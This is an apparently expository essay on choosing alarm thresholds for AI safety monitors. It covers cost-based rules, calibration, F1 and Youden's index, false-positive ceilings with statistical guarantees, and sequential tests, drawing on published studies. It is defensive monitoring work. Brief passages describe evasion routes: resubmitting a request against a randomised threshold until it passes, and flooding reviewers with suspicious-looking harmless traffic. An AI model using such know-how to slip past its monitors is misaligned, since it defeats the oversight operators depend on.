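This stopping rule relies on each step adding fewer detections per false alarm than the one before, but real curves have dents where a later step adds more. For the rival monitor with the same AUROC, the first 10 false alarms on the labelled set add one detection each, while the next 40 add 70 detections, or 1.75 each. Anyone who would accept the first 10 has even more reason to accept the next 40, so the threshold with 10 false alarms is never the best one, however false alarms are weighed against missed detections.

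Provost and Fawcett deal with dents in the curve by drawing its convex hull, the shape a string would take if stretched over the top of the curve from the bottom left corner to the top right. A point below the hull cannot minimise expected cost, whatever the error costs or base rate. All seven of the original monitor's thresholds are on the hull of its curve.

The hull can also cover several monitors at once. For the original and the rival, it follows the original up to the 0.70 threshold and then crosses to the rival, which detects 182 harmful conversations at 500 false alarms where the original detects 180. The line between them has a slope of 3.25. At the service's base rate, the original is therefore the better monitor for anyone who considers a miss less bad than about 3,100 false alarms, and the rival is better for anyone who considers it worse.

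The straight stretches of the hull are reachable too, by choosing at random. For each conversation, the software flips a weighted coin to decide which of two thresholds to apply. If it uses the looser threshold with probability w, then on average

f = (1 − w)f₁ + w f₂ and d = (1 − w)d₁ + w d₂,

which is the point a fraction w of the way along the line between them. The rival could apply its 50-false-alarm threshold to one conversation in five and let the rest through unchecked. It would then average 10 false alarms and 16 detections on the labelled set, better than the 10 detections it gets from a single threshold with the same number of false alarms.

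An operator who minimises expected cost never needs to choose between two thresholds at random. The expected cost of a mixture lies between those of the two thresholds, so the one with the lower expected cost is at least as good. Random choice helps an operator who has to hit a particular rate. Suppose the limit on false positives is 0.3% and only the seven thresholds in the table are available. The best single threshold is 0.90, which detects 55%, while choosing between 0.90 and 0.80 with equal probability detects 62.5%.

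Randomising also lets an attacker repeat a request until it gets through, as Kramár and colleagues point out. With the even coin, a harmful conversation that scores 0.85 raises an alarm half the time. An attacker who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting it past the monitor at least once, unless the operator acts on the earlier alarms.

### When the score is a probability

On live traffic, about 8 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations a day score between 0.70 and 0.80 on the invented monitor, so a score of 0.75 means about a 0.16% chance of harm, not 75%. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the actual chance of harm, so that 2% of the conversations with a score of 0.02 are harmful. For a calibrated monitor, the best threshold can be calculated from the costs without an ROC curve.

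Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it by comparing the two possible decisions about one item. If the probability of harm is p, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_f and staying silent has an expected cost of pC_m. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ C_f/(C_f + C_m).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 1%. The base rate is not in the formula because it is already included in p.

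Both rules set the threshold at 0.70 for the invented service. Conversations scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 have a 0.16% chance of being harmful, which is above the 0.1% cut-off. Those scoring between 0.50 and 0.70 have a 0.03% chance (12 harmful conversations a day among about 40,000), which is below it.

A cut-off of 0.1% raises alarms about conversations that are almost certainly innocent, which makes it look absurdly low. Elkan accepts this kind of consequence. In his example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

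Calibration holds only at a particular base rate. On the labelled set, 16 harmful and 50 harmless conversations score between 0.70 and 0.80, so a monitor calibrated on that set would give a conversation in this range a 24% chance of harm. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a probability to a new base rate, provided that nothing else about the two classes has changed. The formula multiplies the conversation's odds of harm by the ratio of the overall odds in live traffic to those in the labelled set. The overall odds are 1 to 9,999 in live traffic and 1 to 50 on the labelled set, so the multiplier is about 1/200, which turns odds of 16 to 50 into about 0.0016, or a 0.16% chance of harm. An operator who skipped the conversion and applied the 0.1% cut-off to the labelled probabilities would get a threshold of 0.10 and 400,000 false alarms a day.

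Many classifiers rank items well but estimate probabilities poorly. For one common type, whose estimates are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment instead of trusting the formula. For a monitor that outputs raw scores, this means plotting the ROC curve and using the slope rule to choose the threshold.

Elkan also warns against assigning costs carelessly. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The mistake comes from measuring lost profit and actual loss against different baselines.

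It is easy to make a similar mistake with monitors, because a true alarm usually has a cost too. It takes a reviewer's time, and it may come too late to prevent the harm. When correct decisions have costs, C_m in the formulas becomes the cost of a miss minus the cost of a true alarm, and C_f becomes the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of a correct silence. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms but a true alarm prevents only half of the harm, the ratio of C_m to C_f falls from 1,000 to 500, and the best threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80.

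Costs can also differ between items. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. A request for help with a nerve agent and a request for help with spam might both be "harmful" in a labelled set, but an operator with calibrated probabilities for each could set a much lower cut-off for the nerve agent request.

Medical researchers often express the same calculation as net benefit, which counts true alarms and subtracts false ones at the stated rate of exchange. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that it is equivalent to expected cost, up to constants that don't affect the choice. With t for the probability cut-off,

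net benefit = πd − (1 − π)f × t/(1 − t),

where t/(1 − t) equals C_f/C_m. At a price of 1,000, the invented monitor at 0.70 has a daily net benefit of 78 − 10 = 68, which makes it as useful as a monitor with 68 true alarms and no false ones. Never raising an alarm has a net benefit of zero. At 0.30 the figure is 96 − 150 = −54, so the service would be better off with no monitor.

### The weights behind Google's Gemini probes

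Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They give a weight of 50 to false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 to misses and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions, such as how a historical breach worked. They accept occasional flags on harmless security questions but want almost none on ordinary prompts.

Only two of these weights affect the threshold, because the validation data used to set it contain short ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security questions. The quantity to minimise is therefore proportional to 50f + 5(1 − d), and lowering the threshold reduces this quantity as long as the slope of the curve is above 50/5, or 10. The weight of 2 is used to compare finished monitors on the test data, so it does not limit how far the threshold is lowered. In testing, the paper's selected probe flagged 6.7% of short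 harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts.

The weights of 50 on the false-positive rate and 5 on the miss rate combine cost with rarity, because they multiply rates within each class. They therefore don't imply that a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss. In the expected-cost formula, the weight on the false-positive rate is (1 − π)C_f and the weight on the miss rate is πC_m. If their ratio is 10 and we assume a base rate π of 1 in 10,000, one miss is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. The same weights would make a miss as bad as about 100 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 10,000 at 1 in 100,000. Kramár and colleagues mention rarity as a reason for their weights (they write that "true negatives are very rare", though they presumably mean attacks), but we can't tell from the weights alone how much of the factor of 10 comes from rarity and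 how much from cost.

They arrived at these numbers by trial. An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, which makes the critical slope 50 and, at the assumed base rate, makes one miss count as much as about 200 false positives. This led to what they describe as extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. For the type of probe they finally selected, false positives on ordinary prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7% and misses on short attacks fell from 16.7% to 8.6%. Detection therefore rose by about 17 points per point of false positives, which is worthwhile at a critical slope of 10 but not at 50. Part of the difference may come from the training run, which they also pick by weighted error.

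Kramár and colleagues did not fix the weight before seeing the results, and a purist might object to that. In practice, people often decide which trade-off they will accept by looking at what it achieves, and publishing the weight at least lets outsiders see what was chosen. They also tried hard limits on the false-positive rate but dropped them because the sudden jumps in the measure were confusing.

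### Rules that ask for no price

Minimising expected cost requires estimates of the error costs and the base rate. Provost and Fawcett, who designed their method for cases where people can't supply these, observe that both are seldom known precisely and often change. A sceptic might call them unknowable and argue that putting them into a formula only adds false precision. Several popular rules for choosing a threshold avoid using these estimates.

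Youden's index is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, and the rule is to choose the threshold where it is highest. For the invented monitor, that threshold is 0.50, where the index is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The 1950 article that introduced the index said that it treats both errors as equally undesirable and does not depend on the relative sizes of the two groups, according to *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010). Smits shows that these claims are inconsistent. The index is highest where the slope of the curve is 1, and by the slope rule that is the best point only if a miss costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm. Under this rule, the two errors are therefore equally costly only when half of all cases are positive.

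At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, Youden's index therefore weights one miss as heavily as 9,999 false alarms, and the threshold of 0.50 produces 50,000 false alarms a day. On the labelled set, the same rule and threshold give a miss the weight of only 50 false alarms. Smits doubts that anyone's values change with the population in this way, and asks why an oncologist should think a missed lung cancer is worse in women than in men because fewer women have the disease.

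An analyst can also use Youden's index without meaning to. Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007), in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, apply the slope rule to cancer screening and note that statistical packages set the critical slope to 1, which gives Youden's rule, if nobody supplies the costs and the base rate. In their own example, with a prevalence of 300 in 100,000 and a miss counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the critical slope is 3.3.

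The index still has defenders, and even Smits accepts its use in mass screening, where a positive result only sends someone to see a doctor. It might also suit an AI monitor whose alarm merely starts a second automated check, because weighting a miss 9,999 times as heavily as a false alarm is easier to accept when a false alarm does almost no harm. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* recommends the index for evaluating diagnostic tests, but says that deciding which error matters more is a clinical question, not a statistical one. The index seems to conflict with that view because it fixes the answer in advance.

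Another rule sets the false-positive rate equal to the miss rate. The invented monitor reaches that balance at a threshold between 0.50 and 0.30, where both rates are about 8.1%, which means 81,000 false alarms and 8 misses a day. The counts differ so much because the false-positive rate applies to 999,900 conversations and the miss rate to only 100. Between those thresholds, each extra detection adds about 16,700 false alarms. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* advises against the equal error rate for systems that output decisions, partly because it sets the threshold on the same data used for evaluation.

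The F1 score does take account of how rare harm is. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and misses. On the labelled set, the invented monitor has its highest F1, 0.72, at a threshold of 0.80. At the deployed base rate the highest value among the seven thresholds is 0.14, at 0.95. A developer who tuned F1 on the labelled set would therefore deploy a threshold that F1 itself rejects on live traffic.

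Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the rule maximising F1 raises an alarm when the odds of harm are at least TP/(TP + FP + FN), with the counts taken at the optimum. This threshold moves because F1 in effect weights a miss according to the monitor's own performance, whereas a cost-based rule would compare the odds with the constant C_f/C_m. In the running example, F1 treats a miss as equivalent to 250/140, or 1.8, false alarms on the labelled set and 600/45, or 13, in live traffic. For a calibrated monitor, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1.

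Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 has odd results. The worse the monitor performs, the more weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm. Lipton and colleagues show that for a classifier with no information, the best policy under F1 is to flag everything. The decision about one item also depends on the other items in its batch. An item with a 10% probability can be flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but not in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50%, because the cut-off is then about one third.

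If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the default threshold of 0.5 minimises expected cost only when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. The usual measure of accuracy also weights the two errors equally, and Flores and colleagues found it to be the most common measure at two of the three 2024 conferences whose papers they surveyed with the help of a language model. If the two errors cost the same on the invented service, it would be better to switch the monitor off, because even at a threshold of 0.95 it raises 11 false alarms for each true one. If the scores are uncalibrated, 0.5 has no fixed meaning, though for the invented monitor it happens to match the threshold chosen using Youden's index.

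*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how much the rule for choosing a threshold matters in a real filter. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer specifies, as a filter on prompts to a small language model. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of harmful prompts that the language model answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A threshold of 0.60 gave the highest F1 for classifying prompts, while 0.74 gave the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) computed from the final outcomes. They warn that the threshold with the best F1 for classifying prompts may not give an acceptable refusal rate.

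The test set makes F1 especially unsuitable for setting a live threshold, because 720 of its 970 prompts are harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would have an F1 of 0.85.

| Rule | Threshold for the invented monitor | False alarms a day | Implied price of a miss in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 in live traffic | 0.95 | 500 | 13 |
| Highest F1 on the labelled set | 0.80 | 5,000 | 357 |
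| Youden's index | 0.50 | 50,000 | 9,999 |
| Default of 0.5 on raw scores | 0.50 | 50,000 | 3,333 to 16,667 |
| Equal error rates | between 0.50 and 0.30 | 81,000 | about 16,700 |

The weights these rules implicitly give to a miss differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Someone who thinks the right weight is unknowable has no reason to prefer one rule over another, but choosing any of them still commits the operator to the weight it implies.

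### Harm that seems to have no price

Suppose a monitor misses a conversation that helps someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people. Some would say that no number of interrupted users is comparable to that harm, and that a formula that requires such a number rests on a misunderstanding of the problem.

If a miss is infinitely worse than a false alarm, the critical slope is zero and the monitor should raise an alarm on every conversation. No one who offers an AI service to the public accepts that. An operator who runs the invented monitor at 0.50, when moving to 0.30 would catch six more harmful conversations a day, is treating a miss as less bad than 16,667 false alarms. Operators who refuse to state this trade-off still make it, and their refusal makes it harder for anyone else to criticise.

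The number of false alarms worth accepting to prevent one miss is also much lower than the number worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, because it is an average over all misses. Most missed conversations lead to no harm, since the person loses interest, lacks the skill or runs into another safeguard. Suppose one miss in a million led to a disaster, and the operator would accept a billion false alarms to prevent that disaster. Disasters would then add 1,000 to the number of false alarms worth accepting per miss.

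This reply answers the moral objection, but a practical one remains because nobody has measured the chance that a missed conversation leads to disaster. If it were one in 100,000, the same disaster would add 10,000 to the cost of a miss, and the best threshold would move from 0.70 to 0.50. When a few extreme outcomes account for most of the expected harm, an estimate that reflects the uncertainty in this cost may span several orders of magnitude.

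Provost and Fawcett handle uncertainty of this kind with sensitivity analysis. The operator states a range of costs instead of a single figure, converts it to a range of slopes, and checks which part of the convex hull those slopes cover. In their example, harmless cases outnumber positive ones five to one, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss costs between $200 and $250. The slope is then between 0.2 and 0.5, and one classifier is best across the whole range. If the slope could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, three different classifiers are each best for part of the range, and the operator needs more information to choose between them.

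On the invented service, 0.70 is the best threshold if a miss is anywhere from 625 to 3,333 times as bad as a false alarm, so two people whose ratios differ by a factor of five may still choose the same threshold. Ratios from 100 to 10,000 lead to four different thresholds, which produce between 1,000 and 50,000 false alarms a day. Knowing only that a miss is worse than a false alarm rules out none of the seven thresholds, so Smits is too optimistic for this case in saying that a decision-maker doesn't need the exact ratio, only a sense of which error is more important to avoid.

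Even if the range of possible prices is wide, an operator can use the cost table to rule out some thresholds. At a threshold of 0.80, the total cost is about 45% above the minimum if the price is 100, 9% above it at 1,000 and double the minimum at 10,000. At 0.50, the total cost is more than nine times the minimum if the price is 100. An operator who can't narrow the range might reasonably choose 0.80 because it limits how far the cost can rise above the minimum, although it is not the cheapest threshold at any of the three prices.

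Flores and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the choice between monitors. The Brier score, the mean squared error of a monitor's probabilities, averages the monitor's expected cost over every possible ratio of costs, using the best threshold for each. Medical statisticians had objected that this average includes many ratios no clinician would consider, so Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages only over a plausible range.

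Uncertainty about the base rate widens the range. When harm is rare, the critical slope depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the weight of a missed harm relative to a false alarm, so a tenfold uncertainty in each becomes a hundredfold uncertainty in the slope. If one missed harm counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold is 0.50 when one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and 0.90 when one in 100,000 is. The base rate is easier to determine than the weight, because reviewers can estimate it from confirmed alarms, but they can't determine the weight by labelling conversations.

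Even when the operator knows both numbers, the expected-cost formula has another problem. It assigns the same cost to every false alarm, which is reasonable if alarms don't affect one another. Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from those that share a fixed quota, such as allocating a hospital's limited intensive-care beds. Human review is closer to the second kind. At a price of 1,000, the slope rule selects a threshold of 0.70, which produces far more alarms a day than a team of five could read, and a harmful conversation is still missed if nobody reads its alarm.

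## The case for a ceiling on false alarms

A team that can read about 1,000 alarms a day gains little from a rule that sends it 10,000. The operator can instead set a ceiling on the false-positive rate and use the lowest threshold that stays within it, which detects as much harm as the ceiling allows. With a ceiling of 0.1%, the invented monitor's threshold is 0.90, and it detects 55% of harmful conversations.

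The main argument for this rule is that operators can measure false alarms far better than misses. The invented service handles 999,900 harmless conversations a day, and since almost all live traffic is harmless, the operator hardly needs to label it. Someone who counted every alarm as false would estimate the false-positive rate as the alarm rate for all traffic, which is 0.1055%, when the true figure is 0.1%. This estimate is too high as long as harmful conversations raise alarms more often than harmless ones, so if it is under the ceiling, the true rate is too.

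The detection rate is much harder to measure than the false-positive rate. Estimating a detection rate of 55% to within one percentage point takes about 9,500 labelled harmful conversations, which is roughly how many the service receives in three months. Even that estimate covers only the kinds of harm that reviewers can recognise. A new way of disguising requests could suddenly lower the detection rate without changing the false-positive rate. Setting a ceiling on false alarms also doesn't require knowing the base rate of harmful conversations or deciding how bad a miss is.

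### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The theory behind the rule comes from statistical testing. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied tests that reject a hypothesis when the data fall in a chosen region. For a monitor, the hypothesis is that a conversation is harmless, and rejecting it means raising an alarm. They pointed out that it is easy to make false alarms rare by shrinking the region. The difficulty is finding the region that misses the fewest harmful conversations among all those with the same false alarm rate.

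Write p₀(x) for the probability of conversation x in harmless traffic and p₁(x) for its probability in harmful traffic. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule is to raise an alarm when

p₁(x) / p₀(x) ≥ c,

with c chosen so that the false-positive rate equals the ceiling. The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the conversation is of harmful traffic than of harmless traffic.

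The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that has the same false-positive rate. Because the two rates are equal, the alarms that only one rule raises cover the same share of harmless traffic, h, for each rule. Conversations that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags have a ratio of at least c, so together they make up at least c × h of harmful traffic. Conversations that only the other rule flags have a ratio below c, so together they make up at most c × h. The other rule therefore can't detect more harmful traffic.

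The invented monitor's scores show how this works in practice:

| Score | Share of harmful conversations | Share of harmless conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 45% | 0.05% | 900 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 10% | 0.05% | 200 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 15% | 0.4% | 37.5 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 8% | 0.5% | 16 |

The ceiling lets the operator flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic. The operator flags the score band with the highest ratio first, then the next highest, and reaches the ceiling at a score of 0.90. Because the ratio falls as the score falls, a threshold on the score flags the same traffic as a threshold on the ratio.

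That is not true of every monitor. The rival monitor with the same AUROC has a likelihood ratio of 50 in its top band and 87.5 in the band below. At a ceiling of 0.1%, its operator would catch more harm by ignoring the top band and raising alarms on a random quarter of the next one. That would give an average of 17.5 detections on the labelled set instead of 10. Nobody should deploy such a rule, but the example shows that the lemma guarantees the best detection from a score threshold only when a higher score means a higher likelihood ratio. Otherwise the scores need fixing before anyone sets a threshold.

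Neyman and Pearson gave an example of how much the choice of score can matter. They compared two tests that use five observations to check whether a population varies more than expected, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the true standard deviation is double the expected one, the best test misses the increase 42% of the time and a common alternative misses it 49% of the time.

The lemma also assumes a single kind of harm with a known distribution. If there are several alternatives to the harmless hypothesis, the best region against one may be poor against another. In some problems a single region is best against all of them, and knowing how probable each alternative is would not improve the test. This is unlikely for a monitor that looks for both weapons research and spam, so two monitors could meet the same ceiling while finding quite different harms.

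### Setting the threshold from harmless scores

The operator can find the threshold from a list of harmless scores alone.

1. Collect harmless conversations that played no part in training the monitor. A monitor tends to give lower scores to harmless examples it has trained on, which would make the false-positive rate look too low.
2. Give each conversation one score. If the monitor scores every step, keep the highest, because the conversation raises an alarm as soon as any step does. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for AI agents, and it avoids having to assume that the steps are independent.
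3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply the number of conversations by the ceiling and round down. For 10,000 conversations and a ceiling of 0.1%, this allows ten false alarms.
5. Put the threshold just above the next score on the list, here the eleventh. If the tenth and eleventh are equal, go above both.

The threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the scores for harmless conversations. The operator uses harmful conversations only afterwards, to measure how many the monitor detects at that threshold.

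### A daily review budget

Some operators care less about the rate of false alarms than about how many alarms their reviewers can read. Suppose the limit is 1,000 a day. The invented service has 1,055 alarms at a threshold of 0.90, which is slightly too many, and 545 at 0.95. If nothing in between is available, the operator can mix the two at random, as in the discussion of expected cost, by applying 0.95 to about 11% of traffic and 0.90 to the rest:

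0.11 × 545 + 0.89 × 1,055 ≈ 1,000 alarms a day,

0.11 × 45 + 0.89 × 55 ≈ 54 detections a day.

If the review can wait until evening, the team doesn't need a threshold, because it can read the day's 1,000 highest-scoring conversations. That doesn't work for a monitor that has to block a reply before the user sees it.

A budget and a ceiling give nearly the same threshold on an ordinary day, but different ones when traffic changes. If traffic doubled, a ceiling of 0.1% would leave the threshold at 0.90 and double the number of alarms. A budget of 1,000 alarms would push the threshold above 0.95, because a threshold of 0.95 would still produce 1,090.

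The budget works worst during an attack. If harmful conversations jumped from 100 to 1,000 in a day, a threshold of 0.90 would produce about 1,550 alarms, 550 of them real. Keeping to 1,000 alarms would mean applying a threshold of 0.95 to most of the traffic, which would cut detection from 55% to about 46% on the day when reading alarms was most worthwhile. An attacker could also cause such a drop by flooding the service with harmless conversations that look suspicious. The budget therefore needs some spare capacity for such days.

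An operator can also estimate how many more harmful conversations a larger review budget would catch. At two minutes per alarm, an extra hour of review covers 30 alarms. Between the 0.95 and 0.90 thresholds, 30 alarms include about 0.6 harmful conversations on average. Between 0.90 and 0.80, they include about 0.1, so reviewers would find a fifth as many in the same hour.

### How far to trust the measured rate

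The ten false alarms at a threshold of 0.90 gave a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the false-positive rate. The lower end is the true rate at which ten or more false alarms would occur in only 2.5% of samples, and the upper end is the rate at which ten or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. On live traffic, this interval corresponds to about 480 to 1,840 false alarms a day, or 16 to 61 hours of review.

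Choosing the lowest threshold that passes makes the problem worse, because it favours thresholds that did well by luck. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with simulated data in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, half of them harmless on average, and picked the lowest threshold in each dataset with a measured false-positive rate of at most 5%. The true rate was within 5% in only about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

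An operator who wants to be confident needs a margin, and the margin depends on the number of harmless items. Take the most cautious choice, a threshold so high that none of n harmless items raises an alarm. If the true rate were at the ceiling α, the chance of seeing no alarms would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To have at least 1 − δ confidence that the true rate is lower, the operator needs this chance to be at most δ, so

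n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and n comes to roughly three divided by the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Harmless items needed, with no alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With too few harmless cases, no threshold can be shown to keep false alarms under the ceiling. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor was meant to predict whether an agent using a web browser would fail its task, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That was too few even for a ceiling of 10%, so the software set no threshold. Gao points out that the monitor's false-positive rate was zero only because it could not raise an alarm.

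Having barely enough items can also make the threshold stricter than the ceiling requires. In another experiment, on high-stakes messages, Gao had 69 harmless cases and a ceiling of 5%. The threshold had to be above all 69 scores. In testing, it gave a false-positive rate of about 1%, roughly a fifth of what the ceiling allowed, and the probe detected half of the high-stakes messages.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees with confidence

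With more data, the operator can allow a few false alarms in the calibration set and still have a guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two ways of doing this. Conformal risk control keeps the false-positive rate within the ceiling on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If k of the n harmless items raise an alarm, the measured rate is k/n, and the operator uses the lowest threshold for which

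n/(n + 1) × k/n + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, or more simply (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the next harmless conversation. If it comes from the same source as the calibration items, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm if it lands in one of the top k + 1 places, which happens with probability (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 10,000 calibration items and a ceiling of 0.1%, the operator can accept nine false alarms among them, because 10/10,001 is just under 0.1%.

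The high-probability bound is stricter. It keeps the true rate within the ceiling for all but a fraction δ of the calibration sets. The operator calculates an upper confidence limit U for the false-positive rate at each threshold, and uses the lowest threshold with U ≤ α. For alarms, which either happen or don't, an exact version of the condition comes from the binomial distribution:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

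where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The sum is the chance of seeing k or fewer false alarms if the true rate were exactly at the ceiling. With 10,000 items and a ceiling of 0.1%, that chance is 2.9% for four false alarms and 6.7% for five, so at 95% confidence the operator can accept four. Tong and colleagues, Sadhuka and colleagues and Gao all use versions of this rule, while Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is a different formula for U.

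| Rule (10,000 harmless items, 0.1% ceiling) | False alarms allowed | True rate on average | Chance that the true rate is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate within the ceiling | 10 | 0.11% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 0.10% | 46% |
| Exact binomial bound, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.05% | 3% |

An operator has only one calibration set, so a guarantee that holds on average leaves close to an even chance of exceeding the ceiling, though usually by a few hundredths of a percentage point. This risk is acceptable if the ceiling is a rough estimate of what reviewers can handle. If the operator has promised customers or a regulator a maximum rate, the binomial bound is the better choice.

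On the invented labelled set, none of the seven thresholds in the table meets the bound, because the monitor raises five false alarms even at 0.95. The operator would have to set the threshold above 0.95 and detect less than 45% of harmful conversations, at least ten points below the 55% that the measured rate seemed to allow. Collecting more harmless conversations removes most of this loss. With 100,000 of them, the binomial bound allows 83 false alarms and conformal risk control allows 99.

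Gao's monitor for predicting refusals shows the trade-off between false alarms and detection on real data. With a ceiling of 10%, the threshold chosen from the measured rate gave 11.4% false alarms in testing and detected 81.3% of refusals. The threshold from the binomial bound, based on 372 harmless requests, gave 8.7% false alarms and detected 77.8% of refusals. Staying within the ceiling lowered detection by about 3.5 percentage points. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, so both detection rates may be higher than they would be on new requests.

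Both guarantees assume that the calibration conversations resemble those in deployment, and this is often the assumption most likely to fail. The binomial bound also requires the conversations to be independent. Ten thousand conversations from 50 heavy users contain much less information than ten thousand from different people.

### A single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on monitors that watch a language model's output as the model generates it. After each step, a separate model scores the output so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. (Their scores run the other way, with low values meaning unsafe.) They wanted to know whether this simple method could match a more elaborate sequential test.

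Sadhuka and colleagues developed the elaborate method, called e-valuator. It uses the whole history of scores instead of only the latest, and estimates how much more probable that history is in a failed run than in a successful one. This is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, recalculated at every step. If the ratio were exact, raising an alarm when it reached 1/α would keep the false-positive rate within α however long the run lasted, without any calibration data. For a ceiling of 0.1%, the cut-off would be 1,000. In practice the ratio is an estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the cut-off on a separate set of successful runs, using the binomial rule. Schirmer and colleagues included versions of e-valuator with the 1/α cut-off and with the calibrated one.

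Their first experiments used math problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, solved 26%. A model trained to grade reasoning steps supplied the scores. The rest of the experiments concerned harmful content and used two datasets. In one, people had tried over several turns to provoke a model into misbehaving, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored the conversation after each turn. In the other, called FineHarm, a small model trained for the purpose scored single replies token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

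The single threshold kept false alarms within the ceiling in every case, under both rules. The only method to exceed a ceiling was the sequential test with the theoretical cut-off of 1/α, which did so at 5% and 10% on Mistral's answers. The sequential test with a calibrated cut-off caught the most in the conversations with provocation, while the single threshold caught the most on FineHarm. Detection also depended heavily on the quality of the scores. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step grader with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, detection at a ceiling of 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

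The single threshold raised its correct alarms earlier, about halfway through the answer in the mathematics experiments. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite. On problems from the same mathematics benchmark, with a ceiling of 30%, their test halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives, which included a single calibrated threshold. On a question-answering dataset with a ceiling of 40%, their test caught 78% of failures, while the single threshold caught 36%.

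The two teams used different models and different scores, which may explain much of the disagreement. The single threshold in the question-answering test also had a false alarm rate of only 12% when 40% was allowed, which left a lot of room to detect more. Tied scores may be the cause, because a threshold that can't split a large tie has to go above it. Schirmer and colleagues also average delay over the unsafe outputs that each monitor caught, so a test that catches extra, harder cases late in the output looks slower. Their result makes the single threshold a reasonable default, particularly because it takes so little compute, but it doesn't establish that sequential tests are slower.

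Neither study provides much evidence about strict ceilings. Schirmer and colleagues compared scores at ceilings from 5% to 50%. Even the 5% ceiling is fifty times looser than a ceiling of 0.1%, and would allow 50,000 false alarms a day on the invented service. Monitors closer to real use raise alarms much less often. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, and OpenAI's monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on no more than about 0.01% of internal coding sessions.

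The guarantees on false alarms still hold at a ceiling of 0.1%, provided there are enough harmless items, because the formulas work for any ceiling. The findings about detection may not hold at 0.1%. For example, the invented monitor's rival performs slightly better at 5%, so anyone who compared the two at that ceiling would have picked the wrong one for 0.1%.

### Is the ceiling arbitrary?

The mathematics doesn't determine whether a ceiling should be 0.1% or 0.2%. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's question of how many judges should have to agree before a court convicts, and noted that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are. They concluded that theory can show how to control the two errors, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

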